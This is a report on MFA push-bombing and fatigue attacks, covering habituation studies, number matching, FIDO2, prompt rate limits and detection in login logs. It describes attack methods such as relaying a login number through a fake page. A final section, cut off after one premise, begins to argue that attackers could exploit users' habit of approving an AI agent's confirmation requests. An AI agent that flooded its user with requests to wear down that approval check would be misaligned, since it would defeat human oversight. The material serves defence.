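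After a field experiment on consent dialogs, which ask users to agree to something before they continue, Böhme and Köpsell suggested that people's automatic responses seemed to spill over from moderately relevant matters, such as software licences, to critical ones, such as online safety and privacy. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that Böhme and Köpsell had not tested this spillover themselves.

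Vance and colleagues did so with 600 people recruited online. Participants looked at web pages and decided whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon, with ten seconds per picture and a bonus that appeared to shrink with every mistake. After each picture, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to move on. Half the participants saw a security warning in place of the score after their first picture, before they had seen any score boxes. The other half saw it after their fifteenth, when they had already clicked away fourteen score boxes.

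The participants who had already dismissed fourteen score boxes paid less attention to the warning, judging by their response times and mouse movements, and were less likely to heed it. They had not seen this warning earlier in the experiment, so they could not have become habituated to it during the task. The effect also depended on how closely the warning resembled the score box.

Boredom is another possible explanation, since fifteen pictures of Batman in a row might slow anyone's thinking. To check, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning. If people were simply tired or clicking away whatever appeared, their responses to the duck should have suffered as much as their responses to the warnings. The researchers concluded from this comparison that fatigue did not cause the carry-over. Participants were working under time pressure for a small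 payment, which probably encouraged quick clicking in both groups, but that can't by itself account for the difference between them.

A follow-up journal article, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. These again showed that habituation spreads from ordinary notifications to security warnings. They also showed that designers can reduce the spread by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different response. The paper argues that the process is unconscious, so it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when asked.

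The habit plausibly spreads to login prompts, because on a phone they resemble calendar reminders and delivery notices in shape, screen position and buttons. These experiments did not include a login prompt, so this is an inference from that resemblance. They also don't show how many of Microsoft's 1% or Duo's 5% accepted for this reason.

### An attacker who logs in at the same moment

Two groups of researchers have tested login approval itself, both by studying attackers who log in at the same time as the victim. Their results mostly concern confusion. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, call these concurrency attacks. The victim is already expecting a prompt, and the phone shows one for each login.

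An earlier paper, *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021), measured how often this works. The researchers built an imitation login service with prompts modelled on those of widely used apps, and participants used it in a lab for what looked like a login to Gmail. In the attack sessions, the phone showed two prompts from the simulated attacker above the participant's own, which was at the bottom because it had arrived first. Fake Twitter and email notifications, added in some sessions as a distraction, made no statistically significant difference.

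The attack succeeded about 83% of the time. When the attacker's prompts showed the same internet address and location as the participant's, the rate was about 99%, nearly as high as for ordinary logins with no attacker. When the prompts showed completely different details, the rate was still about 68%.

The 99% is weak evidence of carelessness because the prompts were identical. Even a very careful person could not have picked out the right one, although she could have denied all three and started again. The 68% is more revealing because information showing that something was wrong was available on the phone. Jubur and colleagues report that participants often opened the full prompt before answering rather than simply clicking through. This suggests that many saw a strange location and found some way to reconcile it with the login they had just started.

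The researchers also calculated that an attacker who didn't match the details would succeed about 90% of the time with two attempts and 97% with three. This again assumes that each attempt is independent, now with a 68% chance of success instead of 1%. The chance of failing twice is then 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. They did not test repeated attacks. If the same third of people check the location every time, the second and third attempts would raise the success rate much less.

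Several features of the experiment raise the rates. The attacker had perfect timing and two of the three prompts, both in the best positions. Participants were also approving access to an experimental service in a lab. Jubur and colleagues argue that real rates could be even higher, because people outside the lab are in a hurry and habituated to prompts, and because their participants were mostly young, educated and at ease with technology. These points are fair, but the caution people feel when protecting their own accounts is hard to reproduce in a lab, and nobody has shown whether real rates are higher or lower.

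The practical difficulty for an attacker is knowing when the victim logs in. Jubur and colleagues suggest several ways to find out, from monitoring the victim's internet traffic to phoning as technical support and asking the victim to log in as a test. Sometimes the date is enough to go on. In a year of login records for 26,144 people at one university, they found a clear peak on 13 January, the first day of the semester. An attacker could use the morning peak in Duo's data in a similar but cruder way, sending prompts at 8:30 because many people log in around then, without knowing when any particular person does.

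They also checked whether real services would allow the attack. Duo, Authy, LastPass, Facebook and OpenOTP all accepted two logins at nearly the same time and sent a prompt for each. LastPass showed no details of the login, so an attacker would not have had to imitate any. These tests date from 2021 or earlier, and the services may have changed since.

The details on a prompt can help blind users even less. In *Broken Access*, Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena (2025) recorded screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud, and measured how closely the speech matched the written text. The match was above 74% for general text such as a news article, but below 50% for login instructions in 22 of the 33 combinations of screen reader and login method they tested. They transcribed the speech with software and used no human listeners, so the results measure garbled speech, not mistaken approvals.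 Still, a person who hears only half of a prompt correctly is unlikely to notice that it describes someone else's login.

A smaller study looked at an attack that is harder to spot because the attacker's prompt arrives alone. In *Exploring Phone-Based Authentication Vulnerabilities in Single Sign-On Systems*, Tolbert, Hess and colleagues took control of a router between the user's computer and a commercial login service. When the user submitted a password, the router held the message back so that the attacker could log in first. The user was expecting a prompt and got the attacker's. After she approved it, the router released her own login and a second prompt appeared.

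Tolbert and colleagues tried this on seven computer science students over a video call, and all seven approved. For two of them, the prompt showed the wrong operating system and a location thousands of miles away. Two others saw a prompt with a screenshot of a different computer logging in to a different site. They examined it for more than a minute before approving, though both said afterwards that the picture was hard to make out over the call. Another five students were shown a fake login page that relayed what they typed, and they also let the attacker in, two of them by entering a code from a text message.

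All twelve attempts succeeded, but the setting made suspicion unlikely. The researchers owned the account and the phone, and one of them held the phone up to the camera and asked which button to press. The students had nothing to lose and were talking to the person running the study, so they had little reason to object. The study shows that people may miss the signs of such an attack, but its success rate isn't comparable to Microsoft's 1%.

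The students' comments afterwards are perhaps more useful than the count. One said a second prompt "seemed pretty standard" for the service. The researchers had sometimes received duplicate prompts during ordinary logins, probably because of network or server faults, and the students reported similar experiences. People who have seen harmless duplicates have a ready explanation for the next one. Markert and colleagues noted that unexpected emails about logins also often have a harmless cause, most commonly a shared account. Ordinary faults can therefore leave people open to confusion, even if they read every prompt before approving it.

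## Number matching and phishing-resistant login

With simple approval, a user can let an attacker in with one tap, even when the details on the prompt are wrong. Number matching requires the user to enter a number shown on the login screen, which in push bombing is in front of the attacker, not the user.

### How number matching works

An employee logs in to her email on a laptop. After she enters her password, the login page shows a number, say 47, and her phone prompts her to enter it. She types 47 into the app, and the identity service opens the account if the number matches the one it showed for that login.

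When an attacker enters a user's password, the number appears on the attacker's computer. The user's phone prompts her to enter it, but she can't see it. Each prompt also has a new number, so CISA expects number matching to discourage attackers from sending prompts in bulk.

Number matching mostly stops people from approving logins out of habit, because they have to read a number off another screen and enter it on their phone. Duo, which calls its version Verified Duo Push, says the extra step also gives people more time to realise they should refuse.

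Number matching also makes exhaustion much less useful to the attacker. A person who would approve a stranger's login to get some sleep can't do it without the number shown on the login screen. She can only guess it, deny the prompts, ignore them or silence the phone.

When people approve a prompt out of confusion, whether number matching stops the attack depends on what they are confused about. An employee who thinks an application is renewing its session will look for a number and not find one. If she is logging in at the same moment as the attacker, she will have a number for her own login, but entering it in the attacker's prompt will fail unless the two numbers happen to match. But if she believes a caller is from the IT department, the caller can read her the number from the attacker's login.

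### How easy the number is to guess

Microsoft Authenticator has the user type a two-digit number. If all 100 combinations are equally likely, a random guess is right about one time in 100. Okta, another large provider of login services, instead has the user tap the matching number in a list. JMU's *Why Does Okta Verify Sometimes Prompt Me to Press a Number*, a university help page, describes a list of three numbers, so a random tap lets the attacker in one time in three.

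Suppose 10,000 people each receive one unexpected prompt. If they only have to tap "approve", Microsoft's 1% figure implies that about 100 will accept. If all 100 guessed a number instead, about 33 would let the attacker in if they chose from three numbers, but only about one would if they had to type two digits. The difference may be larger in practice, because people can tap one of three numbers almost as carelessly as "approve", while inventing and typing a number takes more deliberate effort.

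An exhausted person might also guess repeatedly. The table shows the chance that at least one guess is right if the person makes one random guess per prompt and the service never stops sending prompts.

| What the user does | Example | 1 prompt | 5 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps one of three numbers | Okta Verify | 33% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Types two digits | Microsoft Authenticator | 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
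| Types three digits | Duo, shortest setting | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Types six digits | Duo, longest setting | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

The figures for a hundred prompts are mostly theoretical, since few people would type a hundred wrong numbers. But the three-number list is a practical problem, because an attack of five prompts is ordinary in Duo's data.

Vendors have disagreed about how long the number should be. In May 2022, StoopidMonkey (2022), a customer on Cisco's support forum, asked Duo for a feature like Microsoft's, so that people wouldn't approve unrequested prompts "from muscle memory". Duo introduced a six-digit code that August. When another customer asked for two digits, a Duo employee replied that "only 100 permutations" was an unacceptable risk for most of its customers. Customers still wanted a choice, and since November 2022 they have been able to set the length from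 three to six digits. Vendors also differ in how users enter the number. Nevis' *Number Matching* describes typed digits, while Futurae presents a list.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a random secret of at least six digits, which the service accepts only once and for no more than ten minutes. The user can type it or transfer it by scanning a code. NIST explicitly rejects choosing from a list because a user could reasonably guess the answer. Okta's list, Microsoft's two-digit numbers and Duo's settings of fewer than six digits all fail to meet this standard.

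Some organisations ask for a number only when a login looks risky. Okta lets administrators require it for every prompt, only for high-risk logins, or never. At JMU the challenge is uncommon and depends on a risk score based on factors such as the internet address and the user's past behaviour. Duo sells a similar option for organisations that don't want to slow down every login. The defence then works only if the system recognises the attacker's login as risky. The intruders Mandiant described connected through home internet addresses in the victim's country, which could keep a risk score low.

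### What the tests show

Microsoft makes the strongest claim for number matching. Weinert wrote that in studies "in live customer environments", number matching and added context (showing the login's location and the application on the prompt) together "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled".

Weinert gave no sample size, time period or comparison group. It isn't clear whether attackers stopped trying or kept trying and failed. The sample size matters because successful attacks are rare to begin with. If 1% of attacked users accept a simple prompt, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 attacked users will accept one, even without a new defence. With about 300 attacked users, that chance falls to 5%. Microsoft may well have had far more than that, since almost 10,000 organisations were using number matching daily when Weinert wrote. Customers had both number matching and location turned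 on, so the result also doesn't show how much each contributed.

There seems to be no independent field test of typed numbers. The nearest experiment tested a weaker design, where the phone and the login screen both show a code and the user taps "approve" if the codes match. Jubur and colleagues had 65 participants go through 24 logins each, some of them attacks, with codes of four or six characters. Participants approved about 98% of their own logins when they used a PC and about 96% when they did everything on the phone. They also approved 49.5% of the fraudulent logins. Neither code length nor device made a significant difference.

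The 50% result is better than the 83% in the earlier experiment with ordinary prompts, although the set-ups differed too much for a direct comparison. It is still poor, given that participants had the answer in front of them, and it supports NIST's decision to withdraw this kind of method. When users type the number instead, the service does the comparing, so they can't approve a login without looking at the number. Jubur and colleagues present the comparison design as Microsoft's, but Microsoft's app now asks users to type the number, so the 50% is not an estimate for Microsoft's current number matching.

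In *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication*, Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021) tried to preserve the speed of a tap while tying it to the login screen. They first staged simultaneous logins with 75 pairs of users and attackers. Only 5% of the users raised doubts, and most approved both prompts. The researchers attributed this to a screen that always looks the same and a habit of tapping "approve", though some users also thought duplicate prompts were normal on a bad connection.

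Prakash and colleagues' alternatives ask the user to repeat on the phone what the login page shows. In one, the page shows which of eight directions to drag a key icon. In another, the user types a two-digit number on a keypad whose digits change places each time, which prevents muscle memory. In a remote study with 40 participants, several of the designs were about as popular as simple approval and generally more popular than typing a PIN. Prakash and colleagues designed the study to measure ease of use. They base their claim that the designs stop attackers on reasoning about how the designs work, and a random drag would still be right one time in eight.

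The argument for number matching rests mostly on its design. It is a good argument, because the service enforces the match however tired or distracted the user is. But nobody outside the vendors has measured how often people find some other way to give the attacker the number.

### Location and application

Unlike number matching, added context gives the user information and leaves the decision to her. An employee who assumes that a prompt comes from her own email may reconsider if it shows the payroll system and a city she has never visited. Added context does little to stop users from approving prompts out of habit or exhaustion.

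Even people who read the details can have trouble using them. Prakash and colleagues point out that place names can't distinguish two logins from the same area. They also note that some prompts add latitude and longitude, which hardly anyone knows for their own location. In the earlier experiment by Jubur and colleagues, most attacks succeeded even when the details were completely wrong.

Number matching is more useful when the prompt also shows context, such as the login's location, because the two fail in different situations. Okta shows the location below the number choices. If an attacker has persuaded an employee to choose the right number, an unfamiliar location may be the only thing left on the phone that could make her reconsider.

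### Where a tap is still enough

Microsoft announced number matching in November 2021 as an optional preview and made it compulsory for Authenticator prompts from 8 May 2023. People whose app is too old to support it can't log in with Authenticator until they update. Microsoft also dropped approvals from smartwatches.

Microsoft's current documentation lists some exceptions to number matching. Users may still see "approve" and "deny" buttons if their organisation runs an unpatched version of Windows Server or an older version of the software that connects Microsoft's MFA to network services such as remote access. Newer versions of that software ask for a one-time code from an app or token instead, but users who haven't registered for such codes still see the buttons. Microsoft tells some companies to switch back to the buttons because their remote-desktop gateway can't handle a typed code.

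Even a few of these exceptions matter, because an attacker with a stolen password can try it on every service a company runs. Cisco Talos found that attackers often target remote-access services. A company that uses number matching for email can still be open to push bombing through an old server its administrators have forgotten.

Microsoft also deliberately skips number matching when someone logs in to one of its apps, such as Outlook, on the same phone as Authenticator. The user only has to answer yes or no. Microsoft argues that this adds no risk because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login. If that always holds, an attacker on another device can't trigger the prompt, and that protects the user better than a two-digit number does.

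### When the attacker supplies the number

An attacker can get around number matching by telling the victim the number on the attacker's login screen and persuading them to enter it. Weinert acknowledged that the attacker would need to share the number through a separate channel, and added that the user shouldn't accept it. This still depends on the user's judgement, though being given a login number this way is plainly odd.

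A caller might say, "This is IT. We're stopping those alerts on your phone. Please enter 47." The request makes sense to someone who has received twenty prompts. The attacker now has to find a phone number, sound convincing and stay on the line while the number is valid, which is much more work than leaving a script running overnight. But the groups the Cyber Safety Review Board studied had already posed as help desks in a few cases, so they could do this.

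Whether number matching would have stopped the 2022 Uber breach depends on why the contractor approved the login. If the contractor accepted out of habit or exhaustion, number matching would very probably have kept the attacker out. If the attacker did pose as company IT on WhatsApp and the contractor believed it, the attacker might still have got in by including the two-digit number in the message.

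A fake site passes on the number without a conversation. The steps are as follows:

1. The victim follows a link to a copy of her company's login page and enters her user name and password.
2. The attacker's server immediately enters them on the real site.
3. The real site shows the number 47 to the attacker's server and sends a prompt to the victim's phone.
4. The fake page displays 47 to the victim.
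5. She types 47 into the app, and the real site opens her account to the attacker.

The victim wanted to log in, the prompt came when she expected it, and the number on her screen was correct. Only the fake login page's web address, and perhaps the location on the prompt, could have warned her. A fake page can defeat one-time codes in the same way.

NIST does not count any method in which people copy codes by hand as phishing-resistant, because typing a number proves that the user has seen it but not that it appeared on the genuine site.

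### Logins that check the site

In a phishing-resistant login, a device rather than the user checks the site's identity. The most widely available form uses FIDO2, a set of standards from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance, together with WebAuthn, the part that browsers use. The device can be a small security key that connects by USB or when held close to the computer, or a chip inside a laptop or phone. A passkey is a login of this sort that replaces a password, and many passkeys sync between a person's devices.

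When the user registers with a site, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The site receives the public key, and the device keeps the private key, linked to the site's domain name. At each login the site sends a fresh random challenge. The browser gives the device the domain it is actually connected to, the device signs the challenge with the key for that domain, and the site checks the signature against the public key.

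A fake site has a different domain, so the device has no key for it and produces nothing that the attacker could use on the real site. The victim can't override this check, even if the page completely convinces her. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in).

Push bombing doesn't work against phishing-resistant login. If an attacker tries to log in to a user's account from another city, the request for a signature appears on the attacker's own computer, but the user's key isn't there. Her phone receives no prompt, so she can't approve the login out of habit, exhaustion or confusion. For keys that connect wirelessly, NIST requires physical proximity and allows a range of at most 240 metres, which keeps a distant attacker from reaching them.

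The user still has to do something, such as touch the key or give a fingerprint. NIST wants this so that malicious software on her computer can't use the key without her knowledge. Since she touches the key at every login, that touch can become a habit too, and software on her computer might exploit it. But the attacker would first need access to the computer, which a stolen password doesn't provide.

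Another method, used by US government smart cards, ties the signature to the particular encrypted connection instead of the site's name. NIST accepts both methods as phishing-resistant but considers this one more secure because it still protects the user if an attacker obtains a fraudulent certificate, the electronic document that a site uses to prove its name.

Neither method stops a bribed employee from lending out a security key, or a deceived administrator from registering an attacker's device. NIST says its protections are not meant to stop people who knowingly share their login secrets. If the account still accepts simple approval as a backup for people who lose their keys, an attacker can request that too.

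### CISA's ranking and NIST's rules

CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) ranks the common methods from strongest to weakest by the attacks they resist. "Not applicable" means the method has nothing for that attack to target.

| Method, strongest first | Phishing | Push bombing | SIM swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 keys, passkeys and smart cards | Resistant | Not applicable | Not applicable |
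| One-time codes from an app or token; prompts with number matching | Vulnerable | Resistant | Not applicable |
| Prompts without number matching | Not listed | Vulnerable | Not applicable |
| Codes by text message or voice call | Vulnerable | Not listed | Vulnerable |

The "not listed" entry for phishing in the third row is misleading, because a fake site can relay a login that ends in a simple approval just as easily as one that ends in a number. The order takes several threats into account. An organisation worried only about push bombing would have no reason to put simple approval above a code that the user has to type. CISA calls text messages and voice calls a last resort, and the Cyber Safety Review Board later criticised them too.

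CISA treats number matching as an interim measure for organisations that can't yet move to phishing-resistant login. It notes that some systems don't support the stronger methods, and that training and enrolling everyone at once may be impossible. It suggests first moving groups such as help desk staff and system administrators, whose accounts can give access to many others.

NIST's current guideline, SP 800-63B-4, published in July 2025, turns much of this into requirements. At the middle of its three assurance levels, which requires two kinds of proof, services must offer at least one phishing-resistant option, but members of the public may choose something weaker. Federal agencies must require phishing-resistant login for their own staff, contractors and partners. The highest level requires phishing-resistant login for everyone, with a private key that never leaves the device. This excludes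 synced passkeys, because syncing copies the key.

A service that sends prompts that require typing a number must limit consecutive failed attempts, and issuing a new number doesn't reset the count. NIST also recommends, but does not require, capping the number of prompts.

### Adoption by 2026

Number matching has spread quickly where a vendor required it, as Microsoft did, and more slowly where each customer decides. The University of California, Irvine, was still using simple approval on the computers that Prapty and Tsudik studied in April 2025. The University of Indianapolis added a three-digit code to its Duo prompts that October and stopped offering approval by phone call at the same time, according to the university's *Use Duo Verified Push*. At Caltech, typing a three-digit code is the most common way to use Duo, according to *How to use Duo Mobile Verified Push*.

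Inconvenience doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle to using typed codes. Duo reported that one early customer turned them on for everyone without telling its employees. Vendors tend to publish stories from their happiest customers, but users only have to type a few extra digits per login.

Phishing-resistant login is not yet universal. US federal agencies must use it for their staff, and major browsers, operating systems and phones already supported it in 2022, but we can't infer from this what share of logins use it. At Caltech, a fake site can still relay the most common Duo method. CISA still advises state and local governments to train employees to recognise MFA fatigue and the abuse of push notifications, which would be unnecessary if nobody could approve a login with a tap.

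## Limits on repeated prompts and what a refusal reveals

A service that still lets people approve a login with a tap can limit how many prompts an attacker sends them. It can cap the number per minute or hour, lengthen the wait between attempts, lock the account after several failures, or withhold the prompt when the login looks risky.

### How strict the limits are

Auth0, a login service that other companies build into their apps, caps push notifications at five per user per minute, according to its *Enterprise Rate Limits*. Each user starts with an allowance of five and gains one more every 12 seconds, so an attacker can keep sending five a minute all night. Auth0 limits text messages much more tightly, to ten and then one per hour.

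JumpCloud, another login company, limits how many prompts can be waiting for an answer. In the 2023 company forum post *Push bombing mitigation*, kramachandran announced that the default would be one per application or device. Another prompt can go out only after the user answers the last one or it expires. Denying a prompt immediately therefore lets an attacker send the next one sooner than ignoring it would.

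Duo has an optional setting that blocks a prompt sent within 15 seconds of an unanswered one. The user then has to wait a minute before requesting another. A delay that doubled after each failure would be stricter. If it started at one minute, the tenth prompt would come eight and a half hours after the first, but a real user who failed twice would wait only three minutes.

By default, Duo also locks an account after ten consecutive failures, including unanswered prompts. The account stays locked until an administrator unlocks it, unless the organisation has enabled automatic unlocking. Akamai's *Configure your lockout policy* describes a default of three failed attempts, again with no automatic unlocking.

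The table shows how many prompts an attacker could send in an eight-hour night to someone who never answers. It assumes that prompts expire after a minute, as Duo's do, and that each unanswered prompt counts as a failure.

| Limit | Example | Prompts in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five at once, then one every 12 seconds | Auth0 | About 2,400 |
| One waiting at a time | JumpCloud | 480 |
| Lockout after ten failures, lifted after 30 minutes | One possible Duo setting | 120 |
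| Lockout after ten failures, lifted by an administrator | Duo's default threshold | 10 |
| Delay that starts at one minute and doubles | Hypothetical | 9 |
| Lockout after three failures, lifted by an administrator | Akamai's default | 3 |

Some lockouts don't cover login prompts. Okta locks an authenticator for five minutes after five wrong codes in a row, but a user who presses "deny" hasn't entered a code. By contrast, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Account lockout*, part of a template for government systems, sets a 24-hour account lock after three MFA denials. Microsoft says its lockout setting for denials affects only people who enter a PIN through MFA software on their organisation's own server. In *MFA account lockout*, an administrator, S.R (2023), found that a test account stayed open after more than five wrong codes, although the limit was five.

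### What a cap achieves

A cap on prompts helps most against exhaustion, because it ends the attack before the user is worn down. It does little against habit, since someone who approves by routine may accept the first prompt. Most acceptances in Duo's data followed one to five prompts, so a cap of five would not have prevented most of them.

How much a lower cap would help depends on whether each repeated prompt gives the attacker a new chance. The table shows how many of the 10,000 attacks in the earlier example (9,900 with five prompts and 100 with fifty) would succeed under two assumptions.

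| Cap per attack | Every prompt has a separate 1% chance | 5% of people accept the first prompt, the rest never accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 525 | 500 |
| Five prompts | 490 | 500 |
| Three prompts | 297 | 500 |
| One prompt | 100 | 500 |

A cap of five prompts barely changes the total under either assumption, but it lowers the risk for the few people who would otherwise receive fifty. If each prompt has a separate 1% chance of being approved, their risk falls from 39% to 5%. If people become more likely to give in as the prompts continue, the cap helps them even more.

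Attackers can also adapt to these limits. A per-user limit doesn't stop someone with twenty stolen passwords from sending three prompts to each of twenty employees. And if a successful login resets Duo's count of consecutive failures, an attacker could send an employee nine prompts every evening, and the employee's own login would reset the count every morning.

If a system allows only one waiting prompt and an attacker logs in just before the user does, the user's own login can't produce a prompt. Her phone shows only the attacker's prompt, without the duplicate that might have made her suspicious.

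Duo's app also stops showing notifications for 20 minutes after a user denies a prompt and marks it as fraudulent, regardless of how many prompts she has received. She can still open the app and approve her own login. Someone who just wants the phone to stop buzzing can therefore silence it without letting the attacker in.

### Lockouts that shut out the owner

A lockout stops the attacker's prompts by blocking all logins to the account, including the owner's. Someone with an employee's password can therefore trigger a lockout on purpose to keep her out of her account. Under Akamai's defaults this would take three failed attempts, and an attacker with 200 stolen passwords could shut out 200 people until the IT department unlocked their accounts. With passwordless login, where a user name may be enough to trigger a prompt, the attacker might not need passwords.

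Ordinary mistakes cause lockouts as well. On the Irvine computers, 4.35% of logins with a correct password failed at the Duo stage. If failures were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 12,000 logins, which is once or twice a day in an organisation with 20,000 daily logins. Real failures cluster, because someone whose phone has no signal will fail every time, so the true number could be much higher.

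Organisations often soften the lockout for this reason. The University of Pittsburgh's *What Happens if I Become Locked Out of Duo?* tells users to wait 15 minutes after five failures. Kansas State University's *Unlocking a User Locked Out of Duo MFA* gives service desk staff a procedure for people who can't wait 30 minutes. But once an account unlocks automatically, the attacker can try again unless someone has changed the password. An attacker can also try to deceive service desk staff who unlock accounts on request.

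Ping Identity lets administrators choose whether a user who reaches the limit is denied access or must use a different login method, such as one that push bombing can't exploit. Requiring a different method lets the account's owner still log in, provided she has already set that method up.

### Withholding the prompt

A service can also check a login for signs of an attack before it sends a prompt. If it recognises the attacker's login as suspicious, the user never sees the first prompt and so can't approve it out of habit or confusion. A cap doesn't prevent that mistake because it still lets the first prompt through.

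*Emphasizing security by default with advanced Microsoft Authenticator features* (Microsoft, 2023) describes withholding notifications when a login comes from an unfamiliar location or is otherwise unusual. The login page instead shows a number and instructions to open the app and enter it. The request is waiting in the app, so a real user who is travelling can still log in. An attacker sees the same instructions, but the account owner gets no notification.

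Microsoft said it had withheld more than 6 million notifications since the rollout began, and that attackers had caused the vast majority. It did not say how it knew this, or how many attackers' prompts still got through. Number matching was already protecting these users from careless approvals, so the main gains were less annoyance and fewer chances for a caller to explain away the prompts.

Duo sells a risk-based option that removes the simple prompt when a login looks risky. The user then has to type a code from the login screen, use a security key or get a temporary code from an administrator. The simple prompt returns after one successful login with a stronger method.

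Duo looks for two patterns of failed logins, one aimed at a single user and the other spread across many. Looking for the second could catch an attacker who moves from employee to employee without reaching anyone's individual limit. Both depend on earlier failures, so they can't protect the first person who receives a prompt. Duo also checks whether the phone is unusually far from the computer or in a different country, and whether the user could have travelled from the location of her last login in the time available. These checks can work on a first attempt, but an attacker who connects through a home internet address near the victim may pass them.

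### The 2024 attacks on Apple users

In early 2024, attackers bombarded Apple customers with password-reset prompts. Dark Reading's *Suspected MFA Bombing Attacks Target Apple iPhone Users* reported that the targets were business and technology executives. KrebsOnSecurity first reported the attacks and interviewed three of the targets.

Parth Patel, an entrepreneur, said the prompts filled his watch, laptop and phone, and that he couldn't use the phone until he had answered every one. After he declined them all, he got a call that displayed Apple's real support number. Patel was suspicious and asked the caller to confirm his details. The caller got everything right except Patel's name, and used a wrong name that Patel had seen only in his profile on a people-search site.

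The callers wanted a one-time code that Apple sends by text message. They could have used it to change the account's password, lock the owner out and wipe his devices.

Another target, a hedge fund owner named Chris, refused the first prompt and immediately received about 30 more. He wondered whether he had set them off by sitting on his phone. The prompts continued for days, and he eventually bought a new iPhone and opened a new Apple account with a new email address, keeping only his phone number. More prompts arrived before he had left the Apple store.

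A prompt on his watch woke a security professional, whom the site called Ken, at half past midnight. "Allow" was the first button, and he had to scroll to find "Don't Allow". Pressing "Allow" would have shown a PIN on his own device that he could have used to change his password, but it would not have given the attackers his account.

The prompts therefore seem to have served mainly to make the phone call believable. Someone who has just refused a hundred resets has good reason to think their account is under attack, so a call from Apple about it makes sense. The attack tries to confuse people, even though the bombardment looks designed to exhaust them.

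The evidence that a rate limit failed is indirect. In 2019, security researcher Kishan Bagaria reported a flaw that let an attacker flood nearby iPhones with file-sharing prompts. He said Apple fixed it with stricter rate limits, and he suspected that someone had found a way around the limit on reset requests. Apple had not answered the site's questions when the article appeared, so it isn't clear whether the limit had a bug, allowed too many requests or didn't exist. 9to5Mac noted that users had been describing the reset scam for at least two years.

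A strict limit would have spared Patel most of the prompts and left his phone usable. It might not have weakened the caller's story much, since the story would have been plausible after three prompts.

### Acting on a refusal

When a user refuses a prompt she didn't cause, the login fails, but the attacker usually still has her password. The attacker also knows the password works, because the service asked for a second factor. Limiting prompts doesn't change this, and the attacker can try the same password on a service without MFA.

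An unanswered prompt is weaker evidence of an attack than a refusal. At Irvine, timeouts far outnumbered denials, and most probably came from students who had left their phone in another room or lost their connection. A service that forced a password change after every timeout would bother many people needlessly. It needs some other sign, such as a strange location or several failures in a row, before requiring a change.

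Microsoft's system combines the two. Weinert explained that when a risky login fails to get approval, the system raises the user's risk level to match that of the login. An organisation can then require the user to change her password the next time she signs in. The new password stops the attacker from sending more prompts.

A report from the user is even stronger evidence. Microsoft rates users as high risk when they report a prompt as suspicious, except in passwordless login. It says organisations can respond by requiring an immediate password change, requiring MFA at every login until someone has dealt with the risk, or blocking logins. Automating these responses depends on the organisation's licence. For those with a cheaper licence, Microsoft suggests that staff find and disable the affected accounts themselves or build their own automation.

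An older Microsoft feature, Fraud Alert, could block a user's MFA for 90 days after a report unless an administrator intervened. The block protected the account, but a mistaken report could keep the user from completing MFA for that long. Topedia's *Fraud Alert feature in Microsoft Entra will be retired in March 2025* gives 1 March 2025 as the date Microsoft planned to start replacing it with the risk-based system.

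Staff may also need to do more than reset the password. In *Process*, the British charity Marie Curie's procedure for these alerts, the IT desk first asks the user whether the login was hers. If it wasn't, staff disable the account, end its open sessions, reset the password and scan the device for malware. The scan matters because malware that stole the old password could steal the new one too.

### Finding the pattern in login logs

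Push bombing leaves a distinctive record, with several prompts to one person in a short time and few or no approvals. Brodsky, in *Everything is Yes*, published searches that Okta's customers could run on their login records. The main one counts the prompts, approvals and failures for each user and session, keeps those that lasted less than ten minutes, and sorts them into four groups:

- The user denied several prompts.
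- The user ignored several prompts.
- The service sent more than three prompts and the user eventually approved one.
- Anything else counts as normal.

The third group is the most urgent because the attacker may already have access. It can also include real users with bad connections, and Brodsky warned that organisations would have to adjust the search to remove false alarms.

The threshold misses an attacker who gets in on the second prompt, because the search classes that login as normal, and it drops anyone who received only one prompt. A version for Okta's older product flags an approval when prompts outnumber approvals by more than two to one, so it would catch a case where the user gave in on the third. An attacker could avoid both searches by waiting fifteen minutes between prompts. Brodsky suggested adding other information, such as whether the login came from a new device or internet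 address, which could expose even an attacker whose first prompt succeeded.

Datadog's *Auth0 Guardian MFA push notifications rejected by user* describes an alert for several refusals by one person. Because it counts only refusals, it would miss an attack that the victim slept through. Staff who receive the alert ask the user about the refusals. If she didn't start the logins, they compare the locations, browsers and internet addresses with those from her earlier logins.

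D'Haese's rule in *Entra ID User Reported Suspicious Activity* checks Microsoft's records every five minutes for reports from users. The response steps, which Detection.FYI reproduces under the same title, include checking whether other people reported something similar around the same time. One report can therefore lead staff to colleagues who ignored or accepted their prompts.

### Training users to report prompts

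An organisation can get early warning of an attack even if most employees don't report the prompts. Suppose an attacker works through a company's staff, and each person has a 10% chance of reporting the prompts and a 5% chance of accepting one. A report would come before the first acceptance about two times in three. The 10% is an assumption, and the report helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker reaches the next person who would accept.

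The evidence that training produces such reports is thin. Brodsky recommended teaching users to recognise suspicious prompts but gave no figures to show whether this works. Duo's data and the study by Markert and colleagues suggest that people tend to do nothing about a strange login message, but neither shows whether training would change that. A proper test would send staged prompts to trained and untrained employees and compare how many in each group reported them, and how quickly.

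Making it easier to report prompts may help whether or not training does. At the University of Missouri System, a user who denies a prompt gets a second message with an option to report it as fraud. Reporting alerts the security team and stops further prompts from the same source, so the user benefits too. The option appears only after a denial, so users who approve out of habit never see it.

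## How an attacker could use an AI agent's confirmation requests

A login service can cap its prompts because a real user seldom needs more than one or two in a row. An AI agent may have good reasons to ask its user for approval a hundred times a day, which is why people worry that an attacker could exploit those requests too. The argument from analogy with push bombing has three premises:

1. An agent sends its user many harmless confirmation requests, and the user gets used to approving them.
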